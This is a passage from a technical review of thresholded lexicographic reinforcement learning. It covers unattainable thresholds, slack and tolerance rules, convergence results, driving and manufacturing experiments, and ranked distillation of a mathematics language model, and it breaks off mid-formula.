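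Maximising also requires the agent to learn how bad each failing option is. Alcaraz describes another design by Neufeld and colleagues in which a supervisor passes only legal actions to the learning agent. When no action is legal, the agent must choose an illegal one, and it may choose badly because it has learned to predict only reward, not future violations. Neufeld's agent with thresholded selection avoids this problem because it predicts violations. If its threshold is zero violations but one of its two actions is likely to cause one violation and the other three, it picks the action likely to cause one.

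Finally, Skalse and colleagues see an advantage in the strict order because the designer doesn't need to know what is achievable. The same advantage applies when a threshold turns out to be too high.

These arguments all assume that getting closer to the threshold has value. That is true of crash risk, but it may not be when the threshold is a physical necessity. Leibniz's ass needs a food return of 20 to survive. Suppose food grows back so slowly that the best possible return is 15. Under the clipped order, the ass eats as much as it can and ignores the thieves, even if a return of 15 only postpones its death and guarding the plates would have saved the food. A designer who knows that near misses are worthless has a different preference, closer to the minus-infinity rule, and should state it.

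### What the last hundredth costs

The usual objection to a strict ranking is that even a negligible gain on the top objective outweighs any loss on the lower ones. *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) calls such an order too rigid for some purposes, such as accepting a minimal risk in return for a large cost reduction. The choice of B over C is open to the same objection, because the clipped order would still choose B if C earned 0.799999 on the top objective.

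Sometimes the gain in the top objective comes entirely from discounting. In the maze that Tercan and Prabhu analyse, the top objective is to reach a goal, with a reward only on arrival, and the second is to avoid penalty tiles. The agent can reach the goal in two moves by crossing a tile with a penalty of 5, or in four moves by going around it. If the reward is 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the threshold is 1, the short route has a top return of 0.9 and the detour 0.729. Both fall below the threshold, so the agent takes the short route and the penalty, even though both routes reach the goal with certainty. With a threshold of 0.7, the routes would tie on the top objective under the clipped order, and the agent would take the detour to avoid the penalty.

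One reply is that the designer chose the ranking, so the fault lies in the specification and not in the agent. Someone who would give up 0.01 of the top objective for 7 units of the second does not rank the first above the second at that level, and should state a different preference, for example by allowing a deliberate slack.

That reply is correct about the order but less convincing about what the designer wants. Anyone who sets a threshold wants the lower objectives to count at some point, since otherwise they could have left the threshold out. An unattainable threshold defeats that purpose without warning. A designer who set the threshold at 0.90, believing the agent could reach 0.95, was willing to give up 0.05 of the top objective for the sake of the second. If they learned that the best achievable value is 0.80, they might well accept 0.79. The clipped order cannot represent this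 preference, because it does not specify how the threshold should change when the designer's belief is false.

Noisy estimates can also reverse the ranking of B and C on the top objective. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, C will look better on that objective about 36% of the time. Because the second objective only breaks exact ties, the agent chooses between B and C largely by chance, even though C is far better on the second objective. If the top objective is a probability of success, the agent needs about 13,000 trials of each action to detect the gap of 0.01 reliably, in the sense that the gap amounts to two standard errors.

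Some objectives do produce exact ties. Success probabilities tied in *Space Traders*, and different moves in tic-tac-toe often lead to the same result. Ties are also common when the top objective is to minimise the largest single cost of a journey, since many routes can share the same worst stretch. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) uses such an objective, but its algorithm still keeps every action whose value is within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best and passes them all to the next objective. With exact values and a tolerance of 0.02, it would select C in the test case.

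A tolerance handles noise well, but an agent that uses one no longer strictly maximises the top objective. It accepts a shortfall of up to $\varepsilon$ at each decision, and the designer has to choose $\varepsilon$. The departure is minor if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than any difference the designer cares about. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough that the agent chooses C because of its second objective, the tolerance is a slack and needs its own justification.

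### Evidence from thresholds set too high

Researchers often train thresholded agents with a series of thresholds to map the possible trade-offs. No published series seems to include thresholds above the best achievable return and report the agent's behaviour there separately. This is likely because, in theory, every threshold above the maximum should reproduce a policy that the series has already found.

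The standard benchmark is deep-sea treasure, a grid in which a submarine can pick up a small treasure nearby or travel further for a larger one. The top objective is the value of the treasure, and the second is to use as few moves as possible. In Dornheim's experiments, the thresholds for the main method range from 0.5 to 100. The versions used for comparison train a separate agent for each threshold, with thresholds halfway between neighbouring treasure values, up to 99. The largest treasure is worth 124, so every threshold is attainable.

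Dornheim's second experiment comes closer. It simulates a press that shapes a sheet of metal into a cup. The agent sets the force on the sheet's holder five times per cup, choosing from seven levels between 2 and 14 kilonewtons. Its two objectives are an even wall thickness and low material use, and it receives rewards only at the end. Dornheim used earlier data to scale the rewards to run from 0 to 1, but drew each training episode's threshold from 100 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1.2. Seventeen of those values exceed 1, so roughly one episode in six had a threshold above the intended range of the rewards.

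The trained agent found policies across the whole range of trade-offs, and their order matched the thresholds well. This shows at least that the method still worked when some training thresholds were too high. But Dornheim gives no separate results for the thresholds above 1, so the experiment doesn't confirm that they all led to the same policy. The experiment may also have included unattainable thresholds below 1, because friction varies at random from cup to cup and changes which results are possible. A threshold just below 1 could be attainable for one cup but not the next.

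The network's design suggests that thresholds of 1.05 and 1.2 should have led to the same action whenever all its estimates for the top objective were below 1.05, because those estimates do not depend on the threshold. But an action that the network wrongly valued at 1.1 would meet the lower threshold and not the higher one.

A direct test would take little compute if the agents stored their values in a table instead of a network. It would train two agents with the same sequence of random numbers but different thresholds, both above any estimate that occurs during training. The algorithm only compares the threshold with those estimates, so the agents should take the same action at every step and finish with identical tables. A third agent with a threshold slightly below $M$ would show how much the second objective gains from slightly underestimating $M$.

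## Measuring the allowance from the best achievable value

A threshold slightly below the best achievable value $M$ lets the second objective count again. Designers can ask for this directly with a slack. They specify how much of the top objective the agent may give up, and the agent works out where the cut-off lies. With a slack of $\delta$, the acceptable policies are

$$\Pi_\delta = \{\pi : V_1^\pi \ge M - \delta\},$$

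and the agent chooses whichever of them has the highest return on the second objective. A policy that achieves $M$ always belongs to this set, so the requirement can never be infeasible.

In the test case, $M$ is 0.80. A slack of 0.05 puts the cut-off at 0.75, which does not depend on the unattainable figure of 0.90. Both B (0.80) and C (0.79) pass, and the agent chooses C because it earns 9 on the second objective, while B earns only 2. With a slack below 0.01 the agent would choose B, and with a slack of 0.20 or more it would choose A.

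With more than two objectives, the agent repeats the procedure for each objective in order of rank, measuring each slack from the best value that the remaining policies can achieve. The car with a safety threshold of 13 braked hard and broke the traffic rules for one extra point of safety. With a slack of 1 on both safety and rules, it would change lanes instead. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) describes a more general model that arranges the objectives in a graph and gives each link its own slack.

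### Giving up absolute requirements

A slack cannot express a fixed requirement such as arriving within 30 minutes. Suppose an agent planning a commute accepts any route at most 20% slower than the fastest. On a normal day the fastest route takes 25 minutes, so the limit happens to be 30. In heavy snow the fastest takes 50 minutes, and the agent accepts a route that takes an hour. On a quiet Sunday the fastest takes 10 minutes, and the agent rejects a pleasant 20-minute route even though it meets the 30-minute requirement.

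The loss is more serious when the absolute level has a physical meaning. The hungry ass with two plates to guard needs a food return of 20 to survive. If the best achievable return is 22 and the slack is 5, a policy that earns 17 is acceptable, so the ass may starve even though another policy could have kept it alive.

The designer also loses the warning that a missed fixed threshold gives, because an agent with a slack can always meet its requirement, however low $M$ is. One could combine the two by keeping the threshold whenever $M$ reaches it and using the slack otherwise. In the test case this gives C. But it also creates an odd jump in the cut-off. With a threshold of 0.90 and a slack of 0.05, the cut-off is 0.90 if $M$ is 0.90, but 0.84 if $M$ is 0.89.

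Slack is more natural where the designer has no absolute level in mind. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use it to limit an agent's negative side effects, such as damage that the agent's model of the world leaves out. The designer can say how much performance on the assigned task is worth giving up to avoid the damage, without knowing how well the agent could do the task.

### Dividing the slack among decisions

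The definition above applies to whole policies, but thresholded Q-learning chooses one action at a time. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, therefore translate the total slack $\delta$ into a per-state slack $\eta$. Their algorithm is a planning method, so it uses known transition probabilities and need not learn from experience. It first computes the best achievable values for the top objective. It then keeps the actions in each state whose value is within $\eta$ of the best, and uses only those actions to compute the best values for the second objective.

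Small losses add up along the way. The value of an action on the top objective assumes that the agent will behave optimally afterwards, but in the next state the agent may give up another $\eta$, and so on. In the worst case, the total loss is

$$\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Wray and his co-authors set $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$ to keep the total within $\delta$. With a discount factor of 0.99, each decision may use one hundredth of the total slack.

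They tested the algorithm on road maps of ten American cities. A partly self-driving car chooses a road at each junction and can drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. The order of the objectives depends on the state. The top objective is to save time while the driver is attentive, and to avoid manual driving once the driver is tired. They allow a slack of 10 seconds on the expected travel time so that the car can favour roads where it can drive itself. Near Boston Common, the computed policy takes direct routes for an attentive driver and longer, self-driven routes for a tired one.

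With a discount factor of 0.99, their rule would turn the 10 seconds of total slack into 0.1 seconds per junction. Suppose a two-second detour leads to a highway that spares the driver 40 minutes at the wheel. The detour would use only a fifth of the total slack, but it exceeds the 0.1 seconds allowed at the junction where it begins, so the car never takes it. A per-state slack of two seconds would allow the detour, but would also allow a total delay of up to 200 seconds.

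Wray and colleagues note that one can relax their bound in practice. Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein examined this later in 2015 and found, as Tercan and Prabhu report, that ignoring the bound gives up the guarantee but can still produce a useful algorithm. Tercan and Prabhu consider slacks that satisfy the bound generally too tight to express what users want. The restriction also applies when the agent cannot observe the full state. For such problems, *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) establishes correctness only within strong slack bounds.

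Pineda and his co-authors also showed that a policy found with per-state slack can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. For example, the car would have rejected the detour no matter how much time it saved the driver. Their remedy is to apply the slack once, from the starting state. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) develops this approach further. The planner first finds the best value of the top objective. It then optimises the second objective while keeping the top one within $\delta$ of that value, and continues down the ranking. Each constraint is feasible because the previous solution already satisfies it. Miura and colleagues count this as an advantage over ordinary constrained problems, which can be infeasible if a limit is too tight.

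The best policy under such a constraint may have to randomise. In their example, one route has a cost of 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and another route has the opposite costs. With a slack of 0.3, the best policy takes the second route 30% of the time, which lowers the average cost on the second objective from 1 to 0.7. In the test case, with a slack of 0.05, the agent can similarly choose A about 21% of the time and C otherwise, which uses exactly all the slack and raises the second return from 9 to about 9.21. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

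Per-state slack remains in use because it is simple. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs*, from December 2025, applies the same small slack $\varepsilon$ at every priority level but gives no rule for choosing it and no bound on the accumulated loss. Its costs are undiscounted, so the losses over $H$ steps can add up to $H\varepsilon$. In its first gridworld experiment, which has a 200-step horizon, a slack of 0.3 could allow a total loss of 60, the difference between the grid's two gateway costs of 90 and 30. A single move that made the worse gateway certain would exceed the slack and be rejected, so a loss this large would have to build up from many small ones.

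### A driving agent with slack

Li and Czarnecki added per-state slack to Q-learning with neural networks. They were concerned about the bias from clipping, and also that a fixed threshold is hard to apply because a network's value estimates are often inaccurate.

Suppose a collision gives a reward of $-1$, the safety threshold is $-0.2$ and the discount factor is 0.99. Under the 1998 update, a safe action should get the clipped value $-0.2$. It does so only if the estimate for the next state is at least $-0.2/0.99 \approx -0.202$. An underestimate of little more than 0.002 therefore makes a safe action appear to miss the threshold. A slack is less sensitive to some errors. If the network underestimates every action in a state by the same amount, the differences between their estimated values stay the same, and so does the set of acceptable actions.

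Their simulated car drives through a crossing of a major and a minor road. It has nine actions, which cover braking, accelerating, keeping its speed and changing lane. It pursues four objectives in this order:

| Objective | How the agent handles it |
|---|---|
| Valid lane changes | A fixed rule removes impossible or forbidden changes |
| Safety | Learned; $-1$ for a collision, or for being less than 3 seconds from one and getting closer |
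| Traffic rules | Learned; $-1$ for failing to yield, up to $-1$ for using the wrong lane, $-0.02$ for failing to go when it has right of way |
| Comfort and speed | A fixed rule prefers to accelerate up to the speed limit and avoids extreme actions |

Li and Czarnecki set the slack on both learned objectives to 0.2 during training, then adjusted the safety slack by hand before testing. When the agent explores an objective, it takes a random action from those the higher-ranked objectives allow. It can therefore experiment with the traffic rules while avoiding actions it already estimates to be unsafe.

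The experiment compared three agents over 1,000 random episodes. The first used a weighted sum of the objectives, the second used the ranking with slack, and the third used the ranking and also learned a separate estimate of the danger from each of up to 32 nearby vehicles.

| Agent | Collisions | Failures to yield | Turning violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranking with slack | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
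| Ranking with slack and separate vehicle estimates | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The first two agents trained for 30 hours and the third for 18, by which time it had converged. On a ring road it had never encountered, the third agent collided in 3.5% of episodes and failed to yield in 0.4%.

The ranked agents clearly did better than the weighted sum, and trying other weights did not help it much. But none of the agents used a fixed threshold or a slack of zero, so the experiment does not show how much the slack contributed. The theoretical guarantee adds little reassurance, because Li and Czarnecki give the same bound of $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds 1, the penalty for a collision, when the slack is 0.2 and the discount factor is above 0.8. The agent's safety therefore depends on its training and on the manual adjustment. In a later thesis, *Autonomous Driving*, Li (2019) concludes that thresholded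 Q-learning is not an exact method and proposes an exact one whose policies depend on the history of the episode.

### Convergence with a small tolerance

Skalse and colleagues use the same per-state test for a different purpose. They want the strict lexicographic order, and need a small slack, which they call a tolerance, because the learned estimates of two equally good actions almost never match exactly. With a tolerance of $\eta$, the actions that survive objective $i$ are

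$$A_i^\eta(s) = \Bigl\{a \in A_{i-1}^\eta(s) : Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}^\eta(s)} Q_i(s,a') - \eta\Bigr\},$$

where $A_0^\eta(s)$ contains all actions. As in thresholded Q-learning, the update for each objective looks ahead only to actions that the objectives above it allow, here the set $A_{i-1}^\eta(s')$.

If the next state offers the three actions of the test case, a tolerance of 0.005 leaves only B after the top objective, so the update for the second objective uses a next-state value of 2. A tolerance of 0.05 also leaves C, which raises that value to 9. Action A's value of 10 would count only with a tolerance of at least 0.20.

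They prove that the agent converges to a policy that is optimal under the strict order if five conditions hold:

1. The numbers of states and actions are finite.
2. All rewards are bounded.
3. Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the episode.
4. The learning rates for each action in each state add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum. The agent must therefore keep trying every action in every state.
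5. The tolerance is positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of two actions, in any state and on any objective.

The proof takes the objectives in order of rank. The top objective's estimates converge as in ordinary Q-learning. Once they are accurate enough, the set of surviving actions in each state stops changing. The agent then learns the second objective as if those were the only actions available, and the same argument applies to the next objective.

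The first four conditions are standard. The fifth is hard to check because it depends on the values the agent is trying to learn. As written, it also excludes exact ties, since a tie would make the smallest difference zero. But without ties on the top objective, the lower-ranked objectives would never affect the choice of action. The proof still works if the condition covers only actions with different values, which is presumably the intended meaning. In the test case, the smallest difference is the 0.01 between B and C, so the theorem covers only tolerances that lead to B and excludes a tolerance of 0.05, which leads to C.

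Letting the tolerance shrink to zero during training does not quite solve the problem. If it shrinks faster than the estimates converge, a small error may make the agent repeatedly discard one of two equally good actions. The authors expect convergence in practice if the tolerance shrinks slowly enough. They also suggest setting it as a proportion of the best value when the scale of the rewards is unknown.

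For a tolerance of any size, they prove a weaker result that needs only the first four conditions. In the long run, the return on the top objective falls short of the maximum by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is

$$\frac{0.01}{1-0.99} = 1.$$

If the agent can earn 1 per step indefinitely, its best return is 100 and an allowed loss of 1 is minor. If the top objective is a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal, the same allowance lets the agent lose the entire reward.

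No smaller bound holds in general. In the paper's example, the agent stays in one state forever and has two actions, one that earns $\eta$ per step and one that earns nothing. With the figures above, the best return is $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$. Taking the worthless action once and then behaving optimally earns 0.99, which is only 0.01 less, so the worthless action is within the tolerance. But an agent that takes it at every step earns 0.

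The return on the second objective is also at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ below that of the optimal policy under the strict order. It may well be higher, as it is when the agent chooses C over B. Without further assumptions, no such guarantee is possible for the third objective or those below it, because a larger tolerance can admit an action that is slightly better on the second objective but whose value on the third could be anything.

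The bound also does not guarantee that the policy converges. Suppose the tolerance in the test case is exactly 0.01, the difference between B and C. The agent then chooses B whenever small errors make the difference look slightly larger, because C is excluded, and chooses C whenever they make it look slightly smaller. The paper describes such oscillation as unlikely but does not rule it out.

### Holding each objective at the level already reached

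Skalse and his co-authors also propose a version that adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from action values. It improves the top objective until progress stops, and records the level reached as $k_1$. It then improves the second objective on condition that the top one stays above $k_1 - \eta$, and so on. For objective $i$, it maximises

$$L_i = V_i + \sum_{j<i} \lambda_j\,(V_j - k_j + \eta),$$

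where each $\lambda_j \ge 0$ is an adjustable weight called a Lagrange multiplier. If $V_j$ falls below $k_j - \eta$, its weight grows and pushes the policy back towards objective $j$. If $V_j$ is above that level, the weight shrinks towards zero. In practice the agent updates everything at once but at different speeds, with the fastest changes for the top objective, and the tolerance shrinks as training proceeds.

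A constraint of this kind is always feasible, because the agent has already found a policy that satisfies it. But $k_1$ may be lower than $M$. If learning on the top objective gets stuck at 0.60 when 0.80 is possible, the agent protects only the 0.60. Under the convergence theorem, the ranked version finds a global optimum, apart from approximation errors, if the underlying single-objective method does, and only a local optimum if that method finds only a local one. For A2C and PPO, two standard methods for improving a policy directly, the guarantee is local for A2C and global for PPO with very wide neural networks.

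### Safety without a stated limit

Skalse and his co-authors compared their agents with three existing methods that require explicit limits. RCPO limits the average cost, AproPO keeps both reward and cost within given ranges, and VaR_AC limits the probability of a high cost. Their own agents minimised cost first and maximised reward second, without information about how low the cost could go. The researchers ran each method ten times on each task.

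| Task | Reward | Cost | Limit for RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | Keeping a pole upright on a cart | Leaving a safe region | 10 |
| GridNav | Reaching a goal quickly | Entering unsafe squares | 5 |
| Intersection | 10 for reaching the destination | 1 per collision | 1 |

The value-based agent used a tolerance of 0.1% of the best value in CartSafe and 5% in the other two tasks. In CartSafe, it earned the most reward among the safer agents, while the ranked versions of A2C and PPO reduced cost more and earned less. In GridNav, where one move in ten goes in a random direction, the value-based agent was the safest but earned no reward. The other two ranked agents were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC and earned the most reward.

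At the intersection, every method had about as many collisions as an agent that acts at random, although it reached the destination more often. Skalse and his co-authors say that the ranked agents fail gracefully here, because they still improve the second objective when the top one proves too hard. A designer who ranked safety first might disagree, because the improvement is in the less important objective. A safety requirement set relative to the agent's own estimates also gives no warning of this failure. With RCPO, the designer could at least have compared the collisions with the stated limit of 1.

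In CartSafe, the value-based agent's performance changed fairly gradually as its tolerance varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, which suggests that the exact choice was not critical in that task. In random problems with 256 or 512 states, learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives.

### Whether a tiny tolerance is enough

Skalse and his co-authors see an advantage in not needing to know the attainable level of safety. Tercan and Prabhu object that very small tolerances avoid the problems of slack only by staying close to the strict order, and that the Lagrangian version is just as strict. They want an agent to learn to treat all values above a threshold as equal, and neither version does this.

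The objection matters most when the threshold is attainable. In the test case, a designer who sets a threshold of 0.60 is satisfied with that value and wants A for its 10 on the second objective. An agent with a tolerance of 0.005 chooses B and gives up 8 units of the second objective for an improvement the designer didn't ask for. With the unattainable threshold of 0.90, agents using either approach choose B, and using a tolerance doesn't require the designer to guess a threshold.

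A larger slack would let the agent choose C, but losses could again accumulate over the episode. Suppose the choice among A, B and C is a single decision in a long episode with a discount factor of 0.99, and the designer can accept a total loss of 0.05. To guarantee that limit, the per-state slack can be at most 0.0005. This is far less than the difference of 0.01 between B and C, so the agent chooses B even if it makes no other concession in the episode. Raising the per-state slack to 0.01 would allow C, but the guaranteed limit on the total loss would rise to 1. Tercan and Prabhu add that in their maze, a uniform slack leads to contradictory requirements.

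## Changing the threshold during learning

A slack starts from the best achievable value $M$, which an agent does not know while it is still learning. It does know how well it has done so far. It can keep a record $h$ of its highest return on the top objective and set the threshold slightly below that record, for example at

$$\tau_1 = 0.9\,h.$$

The threshold then rises as the agent improves, so the designer does not have to guess a value that may be unattainable. However, early results are often a poor guide to what is possible.

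### Thresholds from past results

Hayes, Howley and Mannion proposed a rule of this kind in *Dynamic Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering*, presented at the 2020 Adaptive and Learning Agents workshop (ALA). They were working with several agents as well as several objectives, and Tercan notes that the number of thresholds grows very quickly in that setting. If each of 50 agents needs its own thresholds for two objectives, the designer has to choose 100 thresholds, any of which may be unattainable. Their heuristic instead sets thresholds using results from earlier in training. Tercan gives the example of a threshold at 90% of the highest value achieved.

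*Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) also describes these thresholds as coming from evaluations of the system's previous performance. One alternative it mentions is to train an agent on a weighted sum first and use that agent's results to find the range of each objective.

For one agent with two objectives, the 90% version amounts to a loop:

1. Train for a while with the current threshold, choosing actions by elimination as usual.
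2. Run the current policy without exploration and average its return on the top objective.
3. If this average is the highest so far, store it as $h$.
4. Set the threshold to $0.9h$ and return to training.

In the test case, the designer's threshold of 0.90 leads to B, which scores 0.80 on the top objective and 2 on the second. A threshold of 0.75 leads to C, which scores 0.79 and 9, and a threshold of 0.55 leads to A, which scores 0.60 and 10.

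The loop can produce either of the lower thresholds, or one close to it. If an early policy chose B, the record is 0.80, the threshold is 0.72 and the agent moves to C. If the agent has only tried A, the record is 0.60, the threshold is 0.54 and A meets it. In that case the agent gives up a quarter of the best return on the top objective, although the designer meant it to give up only a tenth.

More exploration does not necessarily correct this. Suppose the agent later tries B and C at random and learns their exact values. All three actions' values still exceed 0.54, so its policy still chooses A. The next evaluation is again 0.60 and the threshold does not change, even though the agent has learned that another action would earn 0.80.

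Taking $h$ from the agent's highest value estimate, instead of from evaluations of its policy, would solve this problem. The record would rise to 0.80 as soon as the agent had learned the value of B. The threshold would then work like a slack of 10%, but errors in the estimates would affect it. It would still depend on exploration. In a longer task, a better policy may require ten particular moves in a row. An agent that picks randomly among four moves on one step in ten would make all ten by chance about once in $10^{16}$ attempts.

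A designer can also set a floor below which the threshold never falls. With a floor of 0.70, an agent that knows only A has no acceptable action, so it maximises the top objective and switches to B or C after trying it. Whichever it tries first, it chooses C once it has learned all three values. But the floor is itself a fixed threshold. If the designer sets it at 0.85, no action reaches it and the agent chooses B.

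Another safeguard is to train on the top objective alone until it stops improving, and only then set the threshold. The Lagrangian method of Skalse and colleagues follows this order and has the same weakness if learning stalls too early.

### Records that are too high

A record can also overstate what the agent can do. Suppose the top objective is the probability of success, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent records the best single episode, its first success sets $h$ to 1. The threshold then returns to 0.90, which is unattainable.

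Averaging over many episodes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the agent evaluates B, which succeeds 80% of the time, in batches of 100 episodes. After a hundred batches, the best one will probably have at least 89 successes, which puts the threshold at 0.801 or higher, above B's true value of 0.8.

Setting the threshold to a percentage of the agent's best return $h$ fails when returns are negative, as they are for costs. If the best return on a collision objective is $-0.20$, 90% of that is $-0.18$, which is higher than any return the agent has achieved. Subtracting a fixed margin instead, as in $h - 0.02$, avoids this.

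When there are several agents, what one can achieve also depends on what the others do. A delivery robot may set a record of 12 parcels while its rivals are still moving at random. Once they learn to collect parcels too, it may never collect more than 9, which would leave its threshold of 10.8 unattainable. If the record covered only recent evaluations, the threshold could fall again, but it would also fall after a period of bad luck or poor learning.

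### Searching for requirements that fit together

Adjusting each threshold separately does not show whether the agent can meet several of them at once. A designer may prefer to leave the thresholds unchanged and find how many of the top-ranked ones can be met together. Tercan and Prabhu suggest a search that does this. Each subproblem in the search is to find a policy that meets the first $j$ thresholds together, and the amount of computation depends on the number of subproblems.

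With $K$ objectives there are $K-1$ thresholds. Adding them one at a time takes at most $K-1$ subproblems, which Tercan and Prabhu write as $O(K)$. Bisection tests about half of the thresholds first, then tries more or fewer depending on the result, and needs at most $\lceil \log_2 K \rceil$ subproblems. For 16 objectives, adding thresholds one at a time takes at most 15 subproblems and bisection at most 4.

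| Top-ranked thresholds that fit together | One at a time | Bisection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 subproblem, unsolvable | 4 subproblems, all unsolvable |
| First 7 | 8 subproblems, 1 unsolvable | 4 subproblems, 1 unsolvable |
| All 15 | 15 subproblems, all solvable | 4 subproblems, all solvable |

Bisection is therefore slower when the top threshold is unattainable by itself. It starts with eight thresholds, then tries four, two and one, and fails each time. Adding thresholds in order reveals the problem on the first attempt.

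The unsolvable subproblems also take more training, because a learner can stop working on a solvable one as soon as it finds a policy that meets the requirements. If it has not found one, its only evidence is its failed attempts, which do not show whether no such policy exists or more training is needed. A planner given the transition probabilities can write the subproblem as a linear program and prove that no solution exists when that is the case.

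One failed attempt to reach a threshold is weak evidence that it is unattainable. Tercan and Prabhu tested their learning method on a maze in which an agent can reach the goal and avoid every penalty tile. Only 4 of 10 training runs, each 4,000 episodes long, found a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. If every solvable subproblem gave a solution in 40% of runs, a designer would need six failures in a row, or 24,000 episodes, to bring the chance of wrongly judging a solvable subproblem unsolvable below 5%. For a new problem, the designer wouldn't know the success rate needed for this calculation.

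False alarms add up over the search. Suppose the learner wrongly gives up on 5% of solvable subproblems and all 15 thresholds can be met together. It completes the search without a mistake 46% of the time if it adds thresholds one at a time, and 81% of the time if it uses bisection. This comparison slightly understates the reliability of adding thresholds one at a time, because each new subproblem can start from the policy that solved the previous one, which should make failures rarer.

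The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. If the search wrongly rejects the top threshold but the agent keeps that threshold and maximises the top objective, the agent may reach the threshold later and go on to the next objective. If the designer instead lowers the threshold to the value the failed run achieved, the agent has no reason to exceed that value.

### One network for many thresholds

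The designer can also postpone choosing a threshold until training is over. In gTLO, short for generalised thresholded lexicographic ordering, Dornheim trains a single neural network to act under a range of thresholds. The user picks one when the agent is in use and can change it without retraining.

At the start of each training episode, the program draws a threshold at random. The agent uses that threshold to choose its actions by elimination, except when it explores, and stores each step. The network then learns from a random sample of stored steps, which may include steps from episodes with other thresholds. The network's estimates for the top objective do not depend on the threshold, so every episode helps it learn what is achievable for that objective.

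If no action in the next state reaches the threshold, Dornheim's update estimates the second objective using the action with the highest top value, which is the one the agent would take. Suppose a state leads to the test case and there is no discounting or other reward. For a threshold of 0.75, the correct estimate of the second objective is 9, the value of C. For a threshold of 0.90, it is 2, the value of B.

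Random thresholds avoid the trap in the 90% rule because they don't depend on the agent's performance. In deep-sea treasure, the submarine task from Dornheim's first experiment, the program draws from 100 thresholds between 0.5 and 100, 84 of which exceed 16. An agent that has found nothing worth more than 16 therefore spends most of its episodes pursuing the most valuable treasure it can find, and poor early results don't reduce that share.

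Dornheim ran each method ten times for 250,000 steps, with images of the grid as input. On average, gTLO found 98% of the task's ten optimal trade-offs. An earlier deep-learning method that trains separately for each threshold found 66%, and a weighted sum found only the two extremes, or 20%. To isolate the effect of sharing a network, Dornheim also trained a separate copy of gTLO's network for each threshold. These copies also found 98% of the trade-offs, but took about 142,000 steps in total to first find the full set, compared with 61,000 for the shared network.

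In the simulated metal press, the separate networks performed better at first, but the shared network performed better after about 1,250 of its 2,500 training episodes. Dornheim gives no separate results for thresholds beyond the achievable range, so we can only predict the shared network's behaviour there from its design.

If the network's estimates are accurate, a user can find $M$ by raising the threshold step by step. In the test case, the agent's return on the top objective would never exceed 0.80. The user could then settle on C, having seen how much return on the second objective B gives up. The training thresholds still have to cover a wide enough range. If they were all above 0.80, the agent would only practise maximising the top objective, and its estimates for the second objective at a threshold of 0.75 would be guesswork.

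### Ranked pass marks for a language model

A language model that solves mathematics problems also has ranked objectives. Its answers should be correct first, then well reasoned, then concise. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, train one model under this ranking by having it learn from several specialists. Some of the thresholds stay fixed during training, while others change with the model's performance.

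In distillation, one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. Here the student writes an answer, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token, or word fragment, at each point in that answer. The student then shifts its probabilities towards the teacher's. This is on-policy distillation because the student learns from its own answers.

Jang and colleagues start from a model with about 30 billion parameters, an internal predecessor of North Mini Code from the company Cohere. They first train specialists from it by reinforcement learning, for example one for reasoning and one for conciseness. The student starts from the same model. At each training step it writes eight answers to each of 64 problems, and a routing rule selects a teacher for every answer:

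1. Check the objectives in order of rank.
2. For a discrete score with a known maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the answer must reach the maximum.
3. For a continuous score, the answer must be at least as good as the average of the eight answers to the same problem.
4. The first objective that the answer fails determines the teacher.
5. If the answer passes every check, the student is its own teacher, so the answer causes practically no change.

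The conciseness score of an answer with $L$ tokens is

$$S = 1 - 0.5\,\frac{L}{16{,}384 + L},$$

so an answer of 16,384 tokens scores 0.75. Leave reasoning aside and suppose, for simplicity, that the student writes only four answers to a problem, all correct, with conciseness scores of 0.70, 0.78, 0.84 and 0.88. The average is 0.80. The first two answers go to the conciseness teacher and the others pass. If the student's answers become shorter and the average rises to 0.86, an answer with a score of 0.84 no longer passes.

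A threshold set at the group's average score is always attainable, because at least one answer meets it. Unless all the scores are equal, at least one answer also fails, so the learner never finishes working on a continuous objective, however good its answers become. The threshold also does not prevent the answers from getting worse, because it falls with their average score.

Choosing the teacher by rank does not prevent a conciseness teacher from damaging the student's reasoning. Jang and colleagues therefore compare the teacher's correction with the one each higher-ranked specialist would make. A correction is a list of numbers, one per possible token, that indicates how far to raise or lower its probability. If the teacher's correction $d$ points partly against a higher-ranked correction $c$, they remove the opposing part:

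$$d \leftarrow d - \frac{\min(\langle d, c\rangle, 0)}{\lVert c\rVert^2}\,c.$$

For example, if $c = (1, 0)$ and $d = (-0.5, 1)$, the result is $(0, 1)$. If $d = (0.5, 1)$, $d$ does not change. They call this step projection and describe the whole method as a local heuristic, with no guarantee that the student ends up optimal under the ranking.

### How much the student kept

Jang and colleagues measure success by retained gain, the share of a specialist's improvement that the student also achieves:

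$$G_i = \frac{J_i(\text{student}) - J_i(\text{start})}{J_i(\text{specialist}) - J_i(\text{start})} \times 100\%,$$

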